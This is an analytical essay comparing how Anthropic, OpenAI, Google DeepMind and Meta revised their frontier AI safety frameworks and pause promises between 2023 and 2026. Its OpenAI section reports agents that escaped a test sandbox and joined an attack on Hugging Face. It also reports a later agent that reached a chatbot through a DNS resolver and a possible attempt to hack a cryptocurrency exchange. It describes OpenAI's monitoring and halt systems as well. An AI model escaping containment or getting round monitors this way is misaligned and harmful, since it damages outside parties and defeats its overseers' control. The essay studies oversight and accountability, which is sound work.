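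Anthropic still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other developers did, but it moved the safeguards for more capable models into a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that every developer reach roughly that level, which is SL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises specific work, including exploratory security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems would search for signs of trouble, and systematic checks on how its models behave.

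Version 2.2's lower threshold for research ability was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing aims of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation attached to it. Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so the public still got much of the analysis that such a case would have contained.

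### The company's diagnosis

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it had hoped in 2023 that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the company would introduce safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. It had expected others to share the work by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one firm. The company gave three reasons why this had not happened.

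The tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models when it was unsure of the risk, as it did in May 2025, but it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

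Government action was slow. Policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. Anthropic still thought effective government involvement was necessary and achievable, but no longer expected it to follow automatically as models became more capable.

Anthropic had found the ASL-3 protections manageable, but it now thought that those it had outlined for later levels might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

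Anthropic could have formally kept its pause commitment by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It wrote that it had rejected this option because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. That deserves credit, since outsiders would have had trouble showing that anything was wrong.

However, the security argument is weaker than it looks. RAND's verdict is about SL5, but the old policy's minimum was ASL-4, which Williams and Freund treat as equivalent to SL4. Anthropic had warned that it might need something stronger than ASL-4, but the verdict on SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible. In version 2.2, the company had written that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it thought that some might not be, and its announcement does not explain the change.

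A pause commitment is meant for the case in which a model is ready before its safeguards are, so it would apply precisely when ASL-4 security takes too long. The diagnosis therefore explains the withdrawal only if there is also a reason to think that pausing would be a mistake. The policy briefly gives one, which is that if a careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Holden Karnofsky gave a much longer argument.

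### Karnofsky's further reasons

Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. Karnofsky (2026) gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the new version of the policy came out. He wrote that he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a central aim of such policies. He saw them as a way to make companies work hard on safeguards, test practices that law might later require, and build agreement about the risks.

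Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause would be unwise. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist. He also thought that some rivals were close behind and would see a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He added that the leading company is the most credible one to propose a general slowdown, so a company that had fallen behind would find it harder to argue for one. He accepted that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, and he had written a private document about what they might be. But he did not trust himself to define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

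His other main argument was that the old rules discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had found that a model had reached one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, of little public benefit. He described an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that safeguards were on track. He did not think that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

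This is the most valuable part of the explanation, because an outsider could hardly have discovered it and it does not flatter the company. It also implies, awkwardly, that Anthropic's assessments in 2025 and early 2026, including the close decision on Opus 4.6, came from people who knew that the wrong answer could be ruinous. Readers have Karnofsky's word that the pressure did not change the results.

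Karnofsky also thought that the distant targets had stopped motivating anyone, whereas ASL-3 had worked because it was ambitious but achievable. A runner, he wrote, gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. To meet the ASL-3 requirement that models resist jailbreaks, teams across the company had to build classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and bring in partners that sold the models on other platforms. He believed little of this would have happened without the policy. For ASL-4, staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect.

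Karnofsky's account differs from the company's on the role of politics. Slow government action was one of Anthropic's three reasons, but Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision. He attributed the revision mainly to flaws in the original design, and disclosed that he had known about one of them when he promoted such policies in 2023. He already thought it unrealistic to protect model weights against states if very powerful AI arrived soon, but had assumed that the companies would aim for it anyway and eventually "figure something out".

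### Objections and replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic had broken a promise. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds. Some, he said, had also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure its models against state-backed hackers. He had answered that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. He recalled that staff dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts.

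Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily get a different impression, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky himself had been consistent over the years. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His consistency does not change what other employees told people. Anthropic's description of the policy on its first page also contributed to the impression. Karnofsky is right about the exact wording, but the company let people rely on a stronger promise than the one it had written.

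A more general objection is that a promise commits its maker to nothing if the maker can amend it at will. Karnofsky replied that "at will" was a poor description because the revision had taken a year of hard work. The delay shows that the policy had some force inside the company, but outsiders had little say. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. The company had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the policy describes as an external body, but the Trust had no veto. Anthropic had to announce changes publicly, but only before they took effect. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 both came out during the year of revision and restated the commitment, while the adviser whose main job was the policy argued for dropping it.

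Anthropic discussed ambiguous tests, politics and security, but did not list lost revenue or investment among its reasons for avoiding a pause. Karnofsky was franker, writing that crossing an upper threshold would have hurt the company and that safety measures should achieve as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He said he does not value business goals for their own sake, but thinks that very burdensome rules provoke a backlash and lead staff to satisfy the letter of a requirement while ignoring its purpose.

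That position is coherent, and a company that falls far behind probably does lose influence over safety. But profit is also a reason to make the same decision, and a full diagnosis would at least have mentioned it. An outsider cannot tell whether safety or profit carried more weight, and the people involved may not know either.

Williams and Freund also objected that if the underlying problem is that no developer can reasonably act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. They acknowledged the political difficulties but thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. Anthropic says it is working on this. Its first list of goals under the new policy included concrete proposals for rules that become stricter as the risk grows. If it ever goes ahead with a dangerous model because rivals are doing the same, its next Risk Report must describe what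 it did to encourage regulation. Karnofsky thought the revision might even help the case for regulation by showing lawmakers that "We can’t leave this up to the companies". He admitted that they might instead conclude that the companies' recommendations were empty talk.

Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, were initially rather negative about the revision. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since it would no longer face the reputational damage of breaking an explicit promise. A pause would also have sent the world a strong signal, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect.

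They became more positive after studying the details. As they saw it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain itself and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that no existing safeguard became weaker, and that Anthropic had promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

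Williams and Freund's argument supports dropping a promise that Anthropic did not intend to keep, but it does not show that the replacement had to be so weak. They suggested firmer terms that Anthropic could have met, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic adopted a narrower rule, under which the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

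### The revision against the four questions

Anthropic names the earlier pledge and the change, but readers have to piece this together from several documents. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company describes its earlier commitment to keep risks acceptable regardless of what others did, and states that it has changed its approach. In the announcement published the same day, it never states that it is giving up a promise to pause. Karnofsky calls this "the biggest change of RSP v3", but he does so in a personal post. Anthropic had also promised to record the differences between versions in a change log, but in the entry for version 3.0 it only describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement.

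Anthropic explains well what prevented it from fulfilling its pause commitment. The company and Karnofsky together give specific causes, admit mistakes and include facts that count against them. The official account omits commercial pressure, which is a real gap, but a small one compared with the usual practice of giving no cause at all.

The third question is whether the successor changes something that bears on the obstacle, and the answer is mixed. A Risk Report lets Anthropic describe an uncertain danger without declaring a model above or below a threshold, and admitting to a high risk no longer triggers a pause. That directly addresses the pressure Karnofsky described. For the obstacles outside the company, Anthropic offers security research projects and legislative proposals, which may help in time. Meanwhile, the positions of competitors and governments have not changed, and Anthropic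 has mainly reduced its own commitments.

The answer to the fourth question is much better than in earlier versions. Anthropic must report every few months on its safeguards, including any that failed or changed, and on any goals it missed. Staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own main procedures, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result. The weakness is that fewer things now count as a failure. If Anthropic releases a model it considers dangerous and properly explains its reasons, it will usually have complied.

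### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This wording brings back the idea of a pause but sets no condition under which the company must pause.

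Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached it by giving significant help to a capable team. Now it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. That seems to require more of the model, but Anthropic also widened the threshold to include weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, whereas the old text concerned far more damaging ones.

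The threshold for automated research proved the hardest to define. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model could reach it by doubling the rate of AI progress compared with what the company would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress used to run at ten units a year and other factors would now have slowed it to five, but AI keeps it at ten. The earlier definition arguably counts this as a doubling, but under the later one progress would have to reach twenty. Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress may stay steady.

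In version 3.4, Anthropic also cut back a protection it had introduced less than five months earlier. It had promised to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and had said that their ability to object would be a check on excessive secrecy. It now promises the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the material was highly sensitive. By the rule set out earlier, this is a small lapse that Anthropic disclosed and explained.

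### How the replacements have worked

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on time. It promised one every three to six months and released the first alongside version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, ten days before the deadline. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that the August report covers the period to 15 July. That is 30 days before publication, the longest gap that version 3.4 allows.

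The most serious disclosure in the report, and the one The Next Web's headline refers to, concerns the classifiers that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. They did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. Contractors are presumably less of a danger than anonymous members of the public, but these classifiers were the achievement that Anthropic cited in February 2026 as proof that its policy worked. The gap was then nine months old and, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed it.

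The episode is evidence against Anthropic's safeguards but in favour of its reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of the reports, but "It turns out I was wrong". He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to reveal them all. His praise assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out something worse, and readers of the public version cannot check this. The August report also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings, from very low to low.

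There is less evidence about the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals by launching its exploratory security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Its log to the end of May records no missed goals. The two achieved goals were easy to grade because starting a project and finishing a report are largely within a company's control. The policy refers to completing the security projects as well as funding them, and Anthropic has replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Grading a goal that depends on results will be a better test.

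Outside review has gone further than the policy required. Anthropic had committed to a full review only if a Risk Report covered a model past the automated-research threshold and had redactions that kept readers from judging the risk. It invited reviewers before either condition applied. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review based on an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic revised the report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first Risk Report on automated research. Each review covered one kind of risk, not the company's whole assessment.

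Anthropic had argued that its models were not close to automating research. METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), objected that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated the work completely. This problem became important later. The reviewers were also wary of survey answers as evidence, because their own research had shown that well-calibrated responses to such surveys are hard to get.

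In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to rud.is, Anthropic seemed less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative.

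In November, METR's review of the August report found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR had also examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. This estimate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's from August, because METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with what its researchers would achieve without AI. Even so, an outside reviewer with access to the evidence had publicly reached a more worrying conclusion than the company.

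On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement was in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Under its policy, expected acceleration counts as well as observed acceleration.

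The nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.2 also counted projected acceleration. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security or else pause. The definitions differ, so the old threshold may not have been crossed on the same day. But the situation that Anthropic's promise was meant for seems to have arrived less than nine months after the company withdrew the promise.

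Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to be honest about thresholds once crossing one no longer had such severe consequences. The November statement fits his prediction. In it, Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter definition of the threshold, which makes it harder to accuse the company of redefining the threshold to avoid it. But Anthropic was also under pressure to disclose this because of METR's findings and its duty to inform investors, so the change in policy may not have been the reason it did. The admission also placed little burden on Anthropic, which had to continue its safety projects but did not have to stop anything.

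It may still lead to compulsory outside review for the first time. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Similar redactions in the company's next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, could trigger the review requirement, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A statement based on future models leaves Anthropic to decide whether any current model has crossed it.

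## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before having to act on it. OpenAI still had one in August 2026, when it announced that a new model might have reached the level of danger at which its Preparedness Framework called for a halt. It stopped some of the work on that model and continued the rest. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on wording from April 2025, when it rewrote the framework and loosened several other parts.

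### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was a 27-page plan for rating each frontier model in several categories of risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Each model received ratings from low to critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate limits for release and for further training.

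The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

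Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, though it had previously ruled out releasing any rated above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the rating enough.

The bigger change is how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. That criticism is fair, since a model may refuse every test question and still help a user who knows how to jailbreak it. Under the new version, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a written report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. This is probably a better way to judge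 safeguards, but it gives outsiders no score to check.

OpenAI also added an escape clause that allows it to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

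These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which did not require the company to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival. But that requirement is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards, and once a dangerous model is available, a company can usually argue that a second one adds little risk. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, though it would have to announce any use of the clause. It did not invoke the clause in its 2026 statements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

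### What OpenAI explained and what it left out

OpenAI disclosed the escape clause in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the framework itself, OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a careless rival would increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

OpenAI was also open about no longer tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. It said it would deal with this risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

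OpenAI introduced those five criteria in the same revision, so they justify the removal only to someone who accepts them. Slow damage to public debate would fail the last criterion almost by definition. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

OpenAI did not mention one change that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out publicly within days. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test both its ordinary models and versions fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. An ordinary test may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out. In the 2025 version, fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI might do if it plans to release a model's weights.

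The framework's change log has twelve entries. In one, OpenAI says it now provides "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but it does not mention there that it removed a requirement. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the change, since outsiders cannot freely fine-tune a model without its weights, and OpenAI still promises to test a version that hardly ever refuses. But weights can be stolen, and OpenAI could have made this case in the log.

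A footnote covers models that OpenAI itself derives from an earlier one. If the earlier model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned or compressed version will normally need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. This is also missing from the log.

The log also omits a change in the timing of tests. The 2023 plan called for tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, but the 2025 version has no such interval. The log does record that OpenAI was giving lower priority to safety drills and that continuous testing would take their place.

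### The promise to halt at Critical

For each of the three risks it still tracked, OpenAI promised in the 2025 framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Like Anthropic with its upper safety levels, OpenAI had not yet defined the standard it promised to meet. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

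Two events tested this arrangement, the first in July 2026. Thousands of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they broke out of their sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down.

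It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and let each type of work resume once it judged that work safe. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.

The second event came on the evening of 6 August, when a test result led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was introducing stricter controls and pausing only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown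 as required by the framework.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. During testing, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

A strict reader could say that OpenAI broke its promise, because the framework called for a halt and some work on Astra continued. Its best defence is that the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified suitable controls, and that OpenAI had done so by the time it formally rated the model Critical. This reading is defensible, but it makes the promise much weaker than it looked in 2025, because a company can meet it by listing new controls in a blog post within a day of the test result. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework first. It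 seems not to have done so, and did not mention this in its posts about Astra, but this is a small lapse at most because an expectation is weaker than a promise.

### What OpenAI admitted about its monitoring

OpenAI published its fullest account of the problem on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it had considered the most dangerous work, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. OpenAI later added that, according to tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company apparently had suitable protections but was not using them where the agents escaped.

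The framework applies most of its safeguards for a High model at release and mainly requires security controls during development. The agents did their damage before any release, which points to a weakness in that design. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it needed "a broader approach" than the current framework.

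In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning available to them. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages three teams of staff. They are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

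OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it, because a cluster also does work that the figure excludes. It's still a substantial expense, and better evidence of serious intent than a statement of principle would be. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company says the figure varies widely with the type of work.

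OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape, although the company had said its new network controls would keep a single compromised workload from reaching the internet. Kahn reports that on 20 September an agent taking an information-search test found it could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up websites' numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and again stopped its most capable models.

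The monitoring seems to have worked better than the barriers this time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors detected the agent exploiting a configuration error, and that the second pause lasted until 1 October. But Transluce, an outside research group, said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared.

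### New rules without a new framework

OpenAI told reporters in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It said its new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the attack. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, the company was still using the old levels for new models, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement.

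OpenAI has instead published its new rules piece by piece. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it said developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

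OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and turned part of this aspiration into a procedure. According to EconoTimes's summary, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. If that system fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

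These rules are more specific than most of the 2025 framework and cover the stage at which the failures occurred, but their standing is less clear. OpenAI's separate May 2026 document on legal compliance calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach to severe risks, yet the framework omits the rules that OpenAI adopted after its worst known failures. The framework has an amendment procedure and a change log, whereas a developer can replace a rule in a blog post by publishing another post.

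### Stopping without a firm promise

OpenAI's pauses are the best available evidence on whether a developer will stop when nothing forces it to. Karnofsky argued that a unilateral pause would help rivals and make Anthropic look alarmist. OpenAI stopped important training twice in under three months. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. An unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2026) said the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

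The first pause is the clearest case of OpenAI going considerably further than its framework required. It came before the finding about Astra, and the framework had no rule that OpenAI must stop training after an accident. The company had promised only to check the information and review its safeguards if they seemed not to be working.

The August slowdown is weaker evidence, because the framework did contain a promise to halt at Critical. OpenAI evidently felt bound by it to some degree. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that it would slow or stop work it could not make safe "as required per our preparedness framework". The August slowdown was also the only one of the three stops that began with a test result rather than an escape. One case is limited evidence, especially so soon after the Hugging Face attack,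 but it is what one would expect if written promises matter most before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The pauses were also short, lasting about as long as it took OpenAI to repair known faults in its security, and OpenAI decided when to end them. Karnofsky and his critics were arguing about a different situation, in which a developer might need years to build the safeguards while competitors carried on. OpenAI has not faced that choice. In late November, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said its pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules covering several developers. That suggests it would not want to rely on its own willingness to stop for long.

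### The promise of 20 percent of compute

OpenAI's best-known promise about resources was separate from its framework. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

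The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources also said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20 percent.

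That summer, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources over several years, and had always meant them for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described that work as additional to its existing safety work on current models.

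The amount changed too. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 1,000 over the next four years. The original promise would amount to 20 units, or 2 percent of what it used. The restated promise would amount to 200 units, but it would be much harder to check because OpenAI could use them for almost anything it called safety, including filters for its commercial products.

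OpenAI does not seem to have published how much compute it used under either version of the promise. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported OpenAI's progress on its promises from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which did not include the compute promise. The 20 percent that OpenAI now uses for monitoring is unrelated, because it is a share of the compute used to run certain models and goes to monitoring those models, not to research into aligning later ones.

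### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has loosened its wording on pauses with much less publicity. METR lists conditions for halting development as a common element of safety frameworks, and the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, included one. If a model triggered a warning before the right protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to ensure that the model did not become dangerous before those protections were in place.

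In the second version, from February 2025, the response to such a model "may involve" a hold. The company also described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and defended it at length.

Google DeepMind did give a reason, arguing that one company's security does society little good if others leave equally capable models unprotected. This is a fair point about theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure developer. It is weaker for the framework's other protections, because a company that keeps its own model from helping with an attack removes at least one source of help. In its announcement, the company presented the revision as a strengthening, describing new security recommendations, a more consistent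 procedure for deciding on safeguards before release, and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It did not describe the softer wording on holds.

The earlier additions were substantive, and the third version, in September 2025, added more. Besides harmful manipulation, it covered models that might resist human attempts to direct or shut them down. It also extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments, more than a year before OpenAI announced its review for models being released to staff.

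Google's main public dispute over a pledge in 2025 was about a missing model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without one. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a six-page card, which outside experts criticised for its lack of detail, and at the end of the month it published a fuller report.

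In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

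In its reply, Google addressed whether it had tested the model but didn't explain why the public had to wait. The signatories had difficulty proving a breach because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results. Calling the release "experimental" is still a poor excuse, because a model's risks depend on who can use it and what it can do. In February 2026, Google and its critics had a similar argument about whether the new Deep Think release needed its own evaluations.

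### Meta's promise to stop development

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, was unusually blunt. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. If a model reached the critical risk level, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. If a model reached the high level, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

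But the conditions for stopping were narrow. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed and Meta could not reduce the risk sufficiently. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the catastrophe. Meta's promise therefore depended on rivals' models, even without a separate escape clause.

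The Future of Life Institute found that Meta has since weakened or dropped even this promise. The finding does not cover how well Meta explained the change, so it is not enough to score Meta on the four questions.

### The four questions applied

In the comparison of the other successors below, OpenAI's August to November measures count as one successor, although the company has not yet combined them in a framework.

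| Successor | Names the pledge and the change? | Says what prevented fulfilment? | Alters something relevant? | Says how a new failure would come to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Mostly, but omits fine-tuning tests | Partly | Partly | Mainly through internal reports |
| OpenAI's measures, August to November 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's restated compute promise, 2024 | Names the pledge, denies the change | No | No | No |
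| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Partly | Partly | Little | Little |

OpenAI's 2026 measures do best because the company identified specific gaps and spent money to close them. They get only partial credit on the last question, even though monitors now alert staff to escapes and employees can propose incidents for public disclosure. If staff disagree about disclosing an incident, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints.

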